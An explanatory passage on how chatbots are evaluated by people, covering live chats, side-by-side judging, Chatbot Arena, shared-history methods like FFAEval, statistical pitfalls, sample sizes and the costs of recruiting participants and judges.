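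The researchers then put the remaining ratings on a common scale. They reversed the scores for "robotic" and "repetitive", so that a high number was always good, and converted each rating as follows:

z = (rating − worker's average rating) / standard deviation of the worker's ratings

Standardised by rater, an 80 from someone who averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes +1, as does a 60 from someone who averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20. A chatbot's overall score is the average of its standardised scores on the seven statements. The method needs several conversations from each person, which favours the crossover design. Dou and colleagues also standardised their ratings, but they had to pool the workers who had only one or two conversations.

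Ji and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed the check, and in the second, 139 of 248 did. The ten chatbots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969. For most of the individual statements the correlation was about 0.9 or higher, but for "robotic" it was only 0.646. In a further run the researchers prescribed the topic, and the overall scores correlated at 0.984 with those of the first run.

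This is good evidence that averages can be stable even when the conversations vary. The workers were free to talk about anything, and two workers with the same set of chatbots chose the same topic for the same chatbot in only 5 per cent of conversations.

A correlation of 0.969 is less impressive to a tester who wants to separate two similar models. The ten chatbots varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Some close competitors changed order between the first run and the second, with one chatbot falling from second place to third and another rising from sixth to fourth. When each pair of chatbots was tested for a significant difference at the 0.05 level, the two runs gave the same result for 82 per cent of pairs.

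The worker check also depends on how people rated the chatbots under test. A worker who happened to get five weak chatbots would be less likely to rate them significantly differently from the bad one, and discarding such workers could make the weak chatbots look better than they are. The effect was probably small in the first run, where between 101 and 114 conversations remained for each chatbot, with about as many for the weak ones as for the strong ones.

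### Judging finished conversations side by side

In Ji and colleagues' test, the person who chats is also the judge. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) gave these jobs to different people. The researchers first collected conversations between people and each chatbot. New judges then read two of these conversations side by side, one from each chatbot, usually with different human partners. The chatbots' messages were in colour and the humans' in grey, because the judges were supposed to ignore the human side. The judges chose one of the two chatbots in answer to a question such as "Which speaker sounds more human?", and the researchers calculated a win rate from the choices.

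The researchers had tested 13 wordings of the questions on pairs of conversations with an obvious winner. When they asked which speaker was more interesting, the best wording produced 86.7 per cent agreement and the worst 69.6 per cent. They limited how many pairs each judge could assess. The first pair was a check, with one conversation between two humans and the other involving a weak chatbot, and they discarded the answers of judges who preferred the chatbot. When both conversations came from the same chatbot, the choices split close to 50–50, as they should.

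The main advantage is that testers can reuse old conversations. Scale ratings from different papers are hard to compare, because judges are influenced by whichever chatbots they saw first. With ACUTE-EVAL, a judge can compare a new chatbot's conversation directly with one recorded years ago. Li, Weston and Roller compared seven chatbots on small talk and had to collect new conversations for only one. Facebook's *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used the method to compare BlenderBot with Google's Meena. Google had not released Meena, so the comparison relied on conversations that Google had published.

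Asking judges to choose between two conversations does not always detect more differences than asking for ratings. In discussions of a set topic, judges' choices showed a significant difference for eight pairs of speakers, while the older ratings did so for six. In small talk, when judges were asked which speaker was more engaging, the choices showed a significant difference for only three of nine pairs, while the ratings did so for five. Smith and colleagues also found mixed results when they compared methods.

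Judges who only read a conversation also lack some of what the user knows. They can see that a letter to a landlord is polite, but they may not know whether it says what the tenant wanted. Liu, Lange and colleagues had outside annotators judge the replies in 60 conversations, and the annotators agreed moderately with the participants (0.44 to 0.51).

A more serious problem arises when the old and new conversations come from different kinds of people. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* points out that Google employees held the Meena conversations and knew which chatbot they were talking to, since some of them wrote "Hi Meena!" BlenderBot's partners were crowd workers. Even if judges ignore the human partner's messages, shown in grey, the chatbot's replies still depend on them.

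In the boiler example, suppose A's transcripts come only from careful tenants and B's from an even mix. A then averages 8 and B averages 6, a difference of two points instead of one. Hiring more judges won't correct this, because the error is already in the transcripts. To get an unbiased comparison, the tester has to assign the original chatters to the models at random, which usually rules out using old conversations.

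Adding judges can't make up for a small number of transcripts either. If a tester collects 1,000 judgments on 100 conversations per model, several judges will read each conversation, and a chat that went badly by chance will count against its model every time. Li, Weston and Roller therefore never showed the same pair of conversations twice, and used each conversation only once when they had enough of them.

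## Talking to several models at once

Much of the noise in separate conversations comes from differences between people and between their tasks. A tester can remove this noise by having one person talk to several models at once. The person types each message once, every model answers it, and the person compares the answers. The first message is the same for every model, but after that the tester has to decide whether each model keeps its own history or all of them continue from a shared one.

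### Parallel chats on Chatbot Arena

The best-known test with parallel chats is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. As *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes it, a visitor types any message and sees replies from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can then vote for one reply, for a tie or for "both are bad". Anyone still undecided can send another message to both models, and each model reads it at the end of its own history. The models' names appear only after the vote.

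Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each chatbot has a strength ξ, and the probability that a voter prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

The method finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two chatbots that have seldom been compared directly. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the second model and 34 ahead of the fifteenth. Such ratings follow the chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The leader would therefore win about 51 per cent of decided votes against the second model and 55 per cent against the fifteenth. With gaps this small, how follow-up messages are treated could change the order if it favoured some models even slightly.

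Good evidence supports asking people to choose between replies rather than score them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same network address, so the increase can't be entirely due to a change in who was voting. Although voters' standards had risen, those who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January.

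### Follow-ups that suit only one model

The comparison is cleanest after a single message, because the visitor writes it before either model has replied. The visitor writes the second message after reading both replies. In the notation used earlier, x₂ comes from u(· | H_A, H_B), whereas in an ordinary chat with A it would come from u(· | H_A). Longer parallel chats therefore do not measure V(A) − V(B), the difference between the models in ordinary use.

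If the tenant with the broken boiler sees A's questions next to B's letter and writes "make it firmer", only B has a letter to revise, so B will probably get the vote.

A follow-up written for one model can also help another. In the earlier figures, A led by one point because hurried tenants gave the missing facts only when asked. In parallel chats, a tenant who answers A's questions sends the same facts to B. B would then score 6 instead of 4 with hurried tenants, and the two models would tie at 7, so the tester would miss A's advantage.

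Longer chats on Arena are not a random sample either. Visitors are more likely to continue when the first two replies seem about equally good, so the models' replies influence which chats become long. A ranking based only on votes from longer chats would have the selection problem that Montgomery and colleagues describe.

For years these difficulties affected few votes. Chiang and colleagues reported an average of 1.3 turns per conversation in January 2024, counting a message and its replies as one turn. Of the 1,260,967 votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 1,087,718 (about 86 per cent) followed a single message. The leaderboard therefore mostly compared first replies. One reason was that the site revealed the models' names after a vote, which ended the blind conversation. The newsletter Interconnects urged the operators to encourage longer chats.

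### New models after every vote

In May 2025 the operators, then called LMArena, began letting visitors continue a conversation after voting. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the site draws two new models after each vote. If the visitor preferred one reply, both new models receive it as part of their history. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model instead receives the last reply on its side of the screen. The two histories then differ, and neither new model wrote the replies in its history.

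The same two models still answer follow-up messages until the visitor votes, and the site then draws new ones, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026. Arena's *FAQ* warns that earlier context may not carry over when the models change, so it is less clear how consistently the 2025 rule for passing on replies still applies.

The change made long conversations more common in the data, but mostly ones in which the competing models had not written all the earlier replies. In the months up to July 2025, about 70 per cent of votes were the first in their session, and 17.76 per cent of those first votes followed more than one user message. If all later votes also followed earlier conversation, about 42 per cent of votes (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.178) came after more than one message. The two competing models had clearly written all the earlier replies on their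 own sides in only about 12 per cent of votes (0.70 × 0.178).

Some models seem to handle inherited replies better than others. When LMArena counted all votes instead of only the first in each session, the scores of every Gemini model, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 fell, while those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rose. LMArena then looked at votes where the inherited reply came from a Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results declined much less from the first vote to the second than they did when the inherited reply could come from any model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's declined even less. The same check on OpenAI's models gave mixed results.

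LMArena concludes that Gemini models do better when they continue from replies by other Gemini models. This is plausible, but the site carried over a Gemini reply only when a visitor had just voted for it. Those visitors may like Gemini's style, or may have asked about something it does well, and either would also help the next Gemini model. To separate these explanations, the site would have to choose at random which reply to carry over.

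### One shared history

In the other approach, all the models continue from one history. Smith and colleagues did this with two models at a time. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FFAEVAL*, extended it to five. FFAEval is short for "free-for-all evaluation", and each conversation works as follows:

1. The person writes a message, which joins the end of the shared history.
2. Every model receives that history and writes a reply.
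3. The person sees all the replies at once, in random order and without names, and picks exactly one.
4. The model that wrote it gets one point. Its reply joins the shared history, and the other replies disappear.
5. The person writes the next message or ends the conversation.

At the end of a conversation, the points determine the models' order. TrueSkill, a rating system designed for games with several players, then combines the results of many conversations. It describes each model's skill by an estimate μ, which starts at 25, and an uncertainty σ, which starts at 25/3. After each conversation, it raises or lowers the estimates according to the order. TrueSkill ranks models by μ − 3σ, a cautious estimate of skill that starts at zero and rises as μ increases or σ shrinks. Because only the order counts, a model that wins a conversation by five points to none gets no more credit than one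 that wins by three to two.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the shared history with a question about favourite singers. One chatbot says it prefers Japanese pop singers, another names Michael Jackson and a third says it has no favourite. The person picks the second reply and asks "Why you love Michael Jackson?" If each chatbot kept its own history, this question would fit only the history of the one that had named him. The other two would probably answer badly and lose another point, a problem the paper calls "cascading bias". With the shared history, all three chatbots continue from the reply that named Michael Jackson.

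### How well the rankings agreed

To test the method, Ma and colleagues had 20 undergraduates evaluate five English and five Chinese chatbots. The English ones included two sizes of BlenderBot, with 90 million and 3 billion parameters, and PLATO-XL, with 11 billion. For reference scores, people chatted with each system separately, starting from the same opening message, so each chatbot worked from its own history. Three annotators then rated each conversation from 1 to 5.

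The students also tried a version of Chatbot Arena's method and a static test in which they ranked single replies. The table shows two kinds of agreement with the reference scores. "Order" is Kendall's correlation, which compares only the rankings, and "scores" is Pearson's correlation, which also reflects how far apart the systems' scores are.

| Method | English, order | English, scores | Chinese, order | Chinese, scores |
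|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFAEval | 100% | 97.7% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Arena method | 60% | 55.0% | 80% | 83.5% |
| Static ranking of replies | 60% | 84.2% | 60% | 77.1% |
| FFAEval with separate histories | not tested | not tested | 60% | 87.8% |

FFAEval reproduced both reference rankings exactly, and the students needed less time for it than for the Arena method. But five systems form only ten pairs. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total, so 60 per cent means that two of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. The other correlation is just as uncertain. With five systems, the usual approximation gives widely overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals of 69 to 99.9 per cent for FFAEval's English result and −65 to 96 per cent for the Arena method's 55.0 per cent.

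FFAEval also differs from the Arena method in several ways at once. It shows five replies instead of two, asks for a choice after every message and uses a different rating system. Ma and colleagues found that the Arena method's ratings depended heavily on the order in which they processed the votes, but they had used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates after each game. Arena also used Elo at first, but Chiang and colleagues replaced it with Bradley–Terry strengths, which are fitted to all the votes at once and don't depend on their order. The present site therefore doesn't have this disadvantage.

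Only the last row of the table isolates the effect of the shared history. With separate histories, the correlation for the Chinese scores fell from 98.6 to 87.8 per cent, as one would expect if cascading bias is real. But this was a single comparison with five systems, and the interval for the lower figure runs from about −2 to 99 per cent. The lower figure was still above the Arena method's 83.5 per cent, though agreement on the order of the systems was lower than Arena's.

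The number of rounds also seems to have mattered. When Ma and colleagues counted only the first one or two rounds of each English conversation, the ranking never settled on the final order. They explain that some systems gave good first replies but did badly later. If current models differ in the same way, a leaderboard based mainly on first replies would miss those differences.

### Does being chosen once help a model again?

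Ma and colleagues also tested directly for cascading bias and report that the chatbot chosen first was significantly more likely to win later rounds (p = 0.0016). However, a good chatbot is likely to win both the first round and later ones even without any bias.

Suppose five chatbots win 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of rounds, regardless of what happened in the previous round. The chance that the first winner also wins the second round is 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05², or 28.5 per cent. If the chatbots were equally good, it would be 20 per cent. With enough conversations, a t-test would find this difference significant even though no choice had affected a later one. Ma and colleagues mention no control for quality, so their p-value doesn't separate bias from differences in quality.

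A better test would compare each chatbot's win rate after being chosen with its win rate after being passed over. In the study described earlier, Liu, Lange and colleagues made a similar comparison, between how often each model won twice in a row and its overall win rate, and found no consistent advantage. But their models shared a history, and cascading bias is supposed to arise when histories are separate. The result suggests only that a model gains little from having written the last reply in a shared history.

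Even comparing each chatbot with itself can mislead, because a person who prefers chatty replies may keep choosing the same chatbot throughout a conversation. Choosing at random which reply enters the history would solve this. One of Liu and colleagues' procedures already did so whenever a worker accepted both replies or neither, which happened in 14 to 20 per cent of rounds with two models. A tester could compare what each model did after its own reply entered the history with what it did after its rival's reply entered.

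### Picking one reply or several

FFAEval forces a choice even when several replies are equally good. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing, using four versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In the first, the worker picked the better reply and the conversation continued from it. In the other two, the worker marked every acceptable reply. If no reply was acceptable, the computer continued with a random one in the second method, and the worker had to write a better one in the third.

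The table shows how often workers selected a baseline model's reply and the competing model's reply. The percentages in the last two columns may not add up to 100 because workers could select both replies or neither.

| Baseline against | Pick one | Mark all acceptable, random reply if none | Mark all acceptable, worker writes if none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Topical Chat | 62% to 38% | 58% to 48% | 58% to 46% |
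| Model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | 62% to 38% | 57% to 51% | 54% to 48% |
| Smaller model | 61% to 39% | 57% to 45% | 57% to 45% |

All three methods favour the baseline, and the gap is widest when workers must pick one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a forced choice can exaggerate differences between similar models. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because each "pick one" result rests on about 200 choices from some 20 conversations. If the choices were independent, the margin of error on a gap of 24 points would be about 13 points either way. Forced choices between equally acceptable replies also can't explain the whole difference for the Wizard of Wikipedia model, because when workers wrote the missing replies, the gap was only six points and only 10 per cent of rounds were ties.

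Liu and colleagues also conclude that forced choice needs fewer rounds, but the reduction seems to come mainly from looking for a larger difference. To detect a ten-point difference with 80 per cent power (the chance of finding a difference that exists), they planned for 196 rounds when workers picked one reply and 667 when they marked all acceptable ones. The standard formula gives almost exactly 196 rounds for telling a 60–40 split, in which the two models are 20 points apart, from an even one. For a 55–45 split, in which they are ten points apart, it gives about 780.

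Marking acceptable replies, unlike a forced choice, shows how often both models fail. In the tests with two models, this happened in 3 to 9 per cent of rounds. But workers accepted a smaller share of the baseline's replies when they saw more alternatives: 87 per cent when they saw no others, 54 to 58 per cent next to one rival and 32 to 37 per cent next to three. Some of the workers who saw only one reply may have approved everything without reading it, which would be hard to detect. But the share also fell between two replies and four, so people probably judged each reply partly by comparing it with the others.

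Workers were asked to write a reply when they rejected all the others, so some accepted poor replies to save themselves the effort. The researchers checked 33 of the workers' written replies, and about 55 per cent were better than the models' replies.

Workers also favoured the first reply they read. With two replies on the screen, they selected the first 55 per cent of the time and the second 49 per cent. Showing the replies in random order spreads this advantage across the models, but a tester who always showed the same model first could mistake the advantage for a difference in quality.

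Ma and colleagues also tried letting people pick several replies, one of which was chosen at random to enter the shared history. The English ranking stayed the same, but the correlation with the reference scores fell from 97.7 to 94.6 per cent. They kept the single choice because people who could pick several replies tended to credit many systems at once, which made the scores less distinct. With five systems, a fall of three points is too small to show which method is better.

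### What a shared history hides

A shared history ensures that no model receives follow-ups meant for another. But when a model writes something wrong or confusing, the person picks another reply, which leaves the mistake out of the history. In ordinary use, the model would have to continue from its mistake.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In an invented example, model A succeeds 90 per cent of the time after a good reply and model B 85 per cent. After a bad reply, A succeeds 30 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent. If the shared history always contains good replies, A leads by 90 to 85.

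On their own histories, the models sometimes have to continue from a bad reply. Let p be the probability that one reply is good. The probability that the next is good is

- 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p for A
- 0.85p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.05p for B.

Both start with a clean history, so their first replies succeed 90 and 85 per cent of the time.

| Reply | A on its own history | B on its own history |
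|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 76.9% | 84.2% |
| Average | 81.9% | 84.4% |

Over five replies, B is better than A by about two and a half points. A would be ahead in a test that stopped after one reply, and slightly ahead on an average over the first three.

A person who picks the better reply each time keeps the shared history almost as clean as the example assumes. If the two models fail independently, both fail in only 1.5 per cent of the rounds that follow a good reply (0.10 × 0.15). Over five rounds, A would average 89 per cent good replies and B 85 per cent. More conversations would make these figures more precise but would not show that B is better in ordinary use.

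The tester could instead add a randomly chosen reply to the history each time, whether or not the person liked it. In this example, A would then average about 82 per cent and B about 84 per cent, almost the same as on their own histories. The match is close partly because the two models fail about equally often. If one failed much more often, the better model would have to continue from mistakes it would rarely make itself. Random selection would also make the person continue from replies they had just rejected.

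A shared history can also hide a good strategy. If the tenant picks B's letter because it looks like progress, A never gets the answers it needed to its questions. If the tenant picks A's questions, B also sees the answers and may win the next round with a letter based on them. Scoring each reply separately gives A no credit for improving another model's later reply.

It is still uncertain how often this changes a real ranking. In the FFAEval study, the reference conversations, where each chatbot continued from its own replies, gave the same order as the shared history, but the study compared only five rather unequal chatbots in each language. Graf and colleagues compared only histories that the models hadn't written. Li and colleagues did have models continue from their own replies, and the effect of those replies varied from model to model. A tester who uses a shared history, whether live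 or recorded, therefore needs at least some conversations in which each model continues from its own replies.

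## What human testing costs

Conversations in which each model continues from its own replies are expensive because a person has to take part in every one. Besides paying for that time, testers have to find participants, have the conversations judged and discard some of them. Sometimes they also have to retest old models before they can rank a new one.

### Paying people to chat

Dou and colleagues published an unusually complete account of their spending. They paid workers $7.50 for each tutoring conversation and $6.50 for each document, or about $20 an hour. Basic pay for 450 tutoring conversations and 459 documents came to about $6,360. The total was about $10,000, or $11 per conversation, with more than a third going to a pilot study, bonuses and the commission of Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace where they hired the workers.

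Other studies used shorter chats. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) had people speak to voice assistants for ten minutes. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) had people discuss their opinions with a chatbot. The largest paid study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), had 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain send the same messages to two models side by side and pick the better one.

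| Study | Time per session | Pay per session |
|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | more than 20 minutes | $6.50 or $7.50 |
| *Putting HUMANS first* | 10 to 13 minutes | $2.75 to $4 |
| *Beyond One-Way Influence* | about 15 minutes | $3 |
| Petrova and colleagues | about 15 minutes | about £2.25 (£9 an hour) |

Patients and experts cost more. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with Google's AMIE before an urgent care appointment. The researchers offered each patient $25, then raised the payment to $50 midway because recruitment was slow. A physician watched every chat by video call, ready to stop it, and spoke to the patient afterwards. Three more physicians later rated each case.

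The physicians' time probably cost more than the patients'. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical advice from language models, paid American physicians $200 an hour to label cases. At that rate, four physicians spending 15 minutes each on a patient would cost $200, at least four times what the patient received for the chat.

### Recruitment and discarded work

The Boston clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. A coordinator screened patients every day, and 140 agreed by phone to take part. Of these, 20 never completed the consent form and six missed the chat. Another 14 started but did not finish, mostly because of technical failures or departures from the study's rules. Collecting 100 complete conversations took from April to November 2025.

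Recruiting through an app is quicker but can be more wasteful. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) invited users of the Google Health app to use a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment. One version of the chatbot had minimal instructions, and two had detailed instructions for guiding the patient through the preparation.

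| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| People randomly assigned to a chatbot | 5,960 |
| People who started a conversation | 1,656 |
| Conversations they held | 1,957 |
| Conversations kept for analysis | 866 |
| Kept conversations that covered all the user's goals | 500 |
| Surveys completed straight after the chat | 460 |
| Surveys completed 14 days later | 95 |

The researchers had to assign about 13 people for every survey completed after a chat. Of the 1,091 conversations they discarded, 835 were empty or had nothing to do with health.

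They also assigned only one person in five to the version with minimal instructions, to collect more conversations with the other two. This made the comparison less efficient. If scores vary equally in two groups, the variance of the difference between their means is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. With 79 surveys in one group and 381 in the other, the comparison is about as precise as one with 131 in each, which would have required 262 surveys instead of 460.

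With paid workers, the loss depends mostly on how strict the tester is. Petrova and colleagues had a language model warn people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and removed anyone who received three warnings. This affected less than 1.6 per cent of participants. Dou and colleagues rejected about 6 per cent of workers. In the live test by Ji and colleagues, 44 per cent of workers in the second run failed the check with the deliberately bad chatbot. If a tester pays those workers anyway, at $11 per conversation, each usable conversation costs almost $20.

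Testers who don't allow for exclusions end up with too few participants. *Beyond One-Way Influence* calculated that it needed at least 264 and recruited 266. It then excluded people who gave incomplete answers or whose messages averaged fewer than 40 characters, which left 249, in groups of 83, 84 and 82. At that rate of loss, it would have had to recruit about 282 to finish with 264.

### The time it takes to judge

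Ma and colleagues recorded how long their students took to evaluate 2,000 replies by each of four methods.

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| FFAEval (several chatbots with a shared history) | 250 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Static ranking of replies | 415 minutes | 335 minutes |
| Separate chats, rated afterwards | 530 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Arena method (two chats in parallel) | 665 minutes | 500 minutes |

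In English, FFAEval took 7.5 seconds per reply and the Arena method took 20. FFAEval saves time mainly because five chatbots answer each message, compared with two in the Arena method, so collecting 2,000 replies takes 400 messages instead of 1,000. The time per message was almost the same in English, at about 38 seconds for FFAEval and 40 for the Arena method. In Chinese, FFAEval was slower per message, at 45 seconds against 30. A person makes only one choice among the five replies to a message, so 2,000 replies are not 2,000 independent pieces of evidence.

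Expert judges can take far longer, especially when they have many criteria to apply. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in Nepali, four health experts had to label more than 30,000 replies on 11 criteria, or over 330,000 labels in total. The work took longer than the researchers expected, and the experts had no time to check each other's labels. The researchers excluded replies with missing labels from the analysis.

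Google split the work between two groups in *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025). First, 189 educators role-played learners in 49 scenarios, chatting with pairs of models side by side. An average of 6.8 educators tried each pair of models in each scenario, or about 333 chats per pair. Then 206 educators and other experts judged the conversations on 25 criteria.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

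Suppose people rate each conversation from 1 to 5. Let s be the standard deviation of the ratings, d the smallest difference between two models' average ratings that the tester wants to detect, and n the number of independent conversations with each model. The standard error of the difference between the averages is s√(2/n).

Testers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when none exists, which requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of getting such a result when the true difference is d, they need d to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting d equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

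n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

In the ratings that Smith and colleagues collected, s was between 0.8 and 1.3. With s = 1 and d = 0.2, n is 392 conversations per model. Comparing two models therefore takes 784 conversations, which cost about $8,600 at $11 each.

| Difference to detect | Conversations per model | Cost for two models | Cost for ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 98 | $2,200 | $10,800 |
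| 0.2 points | 392 | $8,600 | $43,100 |
| 0.1 points | 1,568 | $34,500 | $172,500 |

Halving d, the difference to be detected, quadruples the number of conversations needed, because d is squared. Doubling s, the spread of the ratings, has the same effect. To detect a difference of 0.2 points, a tester needs 251 conversations per model if s is 0.8 and 663 if s is 1.3.

If s was 1.5, Dou and colleagues would have needed about 258 conversations per model, five times as many as they had, to detect the 0.37-point gap between the best and worst of the seven closely rated models in the document task. A conversation with one of the simulated users they were testing cost less than 3 per cent as much as one with a person.

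The table's cost for ten models is too low if the tester wants to compare every pair. Ten models form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5 per cent level would find about two false differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of pairs. The formula's 1.96 then becomes 3.26, and detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes about 840 conversations per model, at a total cost of about $92,000.

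Asking people to choose between models instead of rating them requires a similar sample size. It takes about 780 independent comparisons to tell a win rate of 55 per cent from an even split, close to the 784 conversations needed to detect a rating difference of 0.2. The numbers are similar because the two differences are about equally large. If ratings follow a bell curve with s = 1, a model that leads by 0.2 points gets the higher rating in about 56 per cent of random pairings.

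Whether the costs are also equal depends on how the tester makes the comparisons. With two models side by side, each chat provides one comparison. If judges instead read pairs of separate conversations and no conversation appears twice, 780 comparisons need 1,560 conversations, which cost about $17,200, not including the judges' pay.

Ties further raise the number of comparisons needed. Petrova and colleagues found that participants declared a tie in 10 per cent of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, but in 65 per cent when asked about trust, ethics and safety. At those rates, a tester would need about 870 comparisons to get 780 decisions on the overall winner and about 2,230 to get as many on trust.

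Few studies reach these numbers for every pair. Google's 333 chats per pair are enough to detect a win rate of about 58 per cent, if the chats are independent. Petrova and colleagues collected about 24,000 comparisons at £2.25 each, or roughly £54,000 in pay. Their 28 models form 378 pairs, so the average is only 63 comparisons per pair. They made better use of these comparisons by matching models whose order was most uncertain and fitting one statistical model to all the results. They estimated a 95.6 per cent probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 28, but couldn't reliably separate many of the lower-ranked models.

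### Volunteers

Using volunteers makes more comparisons affordable. At £2.25 each, the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard would have cost about £21 million. But people who choose to visit such a website may have different preferences from everyone else, and Petrova and colleagues criticise Arena for relying on them. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

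But their data support it. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

Differences like these can reverse a result. Suppose 60 per cent of younger people and 42 per cent of older people prefer model A to model B. If 80 per cent of the volunteers are young, A wins 56.4 per cent of their votes (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 42). In a population where only 35 per cent are young, it would win 48.3 per cent. Collecting more votes from the same volunteers would not correct this error, but it would make the tester more confident in the result.

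A tester who knows the voters' ages can give the older ones more weight, but the result then depends heavily on a small group. In this example, 1,000 weighted votes are about as precise as 440 from a representative sample. Weighting also corrects only for traits the tester has measured. A 60-year-old who tries out chatbots for fun may not judge them as other 60-year-olds would. Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to match the American and British censuses, but their participants had also chosen to take part, by signing up for online studies.

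Medical studies have the same difficulty. Tan and colleagues think their volunteers, all Android users of a health app, were probably more comfortable with technology and better informed about health than most patients. In the Boston study, people over 60 made more than half of all urgent care visits, but only 39 per cent of the participants said they were 50 or older. Patients needed a computer because the researchers did not allow phones for the chat.

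### Which method needs the fewest hours

A tester can also save money by choosing a method that reveals differences sooner. When Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot with its three variants, they also counted the hours that workers spent:

- 5.73 hours per pair of models for choosing between replies during a chat
- 6.03 hours per pair for choosing between finished conversations
- 4.39 hours per model for rating each reply and then the whole conversation.

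Ratings took less time per question than these figures suggest, because workers rating a model answered all three of the study's questions (on preference, humanness and interestingness), while workers choosing between models answered only one. Rating four models on all three questions therefore takes 17.6 hours. Choosing between replies takes 51.6 hours for the three pairs that Smith and colleagues tested, and would take 103 hours for all six possible pairs.

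The methods varied widely in how clearly they favoured BlenderBot, and a cheap method is of little use if it misses the difference between chatbots. The table gives BlenderBot's win rates when judges were asked which chatbot seemed more human. In "self-play", each model wrote both sides of a conversation, and judges chose between the resulting conversations.

| BlenderBot against | Choice between replies | Choice between conversations | Same, with self-play | Rating per reply | Rating per conversation |
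|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant with shorter replies | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Smaller variant | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| Variant without dialogue training | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |

The win rate against the variant without dialogue training was 93 per cent when testers chose between replies, and 54 to 73 per cent with the other methods. That variant often wrote nonsensical replies, which are probably easiest to notice in the middle of a chat, particularly beside a better reply.

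Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. The 93 per cent is the share of conversations in which workers chose BlenderBot at more turns than its rival, leaving out the first turn. When Smith and colleagues counted every choice separately, BlenderBot won 81 per cent of them. Counting by conversation exaggerates a lead. BlenderBot won 84 per cent of turns after the first, and if turns were independent, a model with that rate would win a majority of five turns in about 97 per cent of conversations. The researchers counted by conversation because it separated the models best. Even the 81 per cent is higher than the result from any other method for this pair.

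The same method did poorly at comparing BlenderBot with its smaller variant. Both models had learned from the same dialogues and usually gave sensible replies, so in a single turn one reply was seldom obviously worse. Workers also preferred BlenderBot's reply in only 29 per cent of first turns, apparently because the smaller model was more likely to answer "Hi!" with a greeting. Any remaining difference was easier to see over a whole conversation. The shared history may also have hidden some of the difference, since both models continued from whichever reply the worker had preferred.

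Self-play conversations take no human time to produce, although people still have to judge them. Across the three pairs and three questions, win rates from self-play differed from those with human partners by an average of about five percentage points, and BlenderBot had the higher win rate in every self-play comparison. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The largest was on which chatbot was more interesting, where BlenderBot's win rate against the variant with shorter replies was 85 per cent with human partners and 73 per cent in self-play. Three pairs of closely related models are too few to show that self-play would work as well for others. Smith and colleagues also advise some scepticism because no human guides the conversation.

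The cheapest method depends on how the models differ, which a tester often doesn't know in advance.

### Testing old models again

Ratings from different days can't safely be compared, so a tester who adds a new model later has to rate the old ones again.

Testing ten models at once takes ten sets of ratings. If the models come out one at a time and the tester rates all the earlier ones again with each new model, the total is 2 + 3 + … + 10, or 54 sets. At 392 conversations per set and $11 per conversation, the cost rises from about $43,000 to about $233,000.

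Testing each new model alongside one reference model is cheaper. It takes 18 sets and costs about $78,000. The tester can then compare a new model with an older one by how far each leads the reference. But this estimate combines four averages instead of two, which doubles its variance, so the tester needs twice as many conversations for the same precision. The method also works only if a change of workers affects all models equally.
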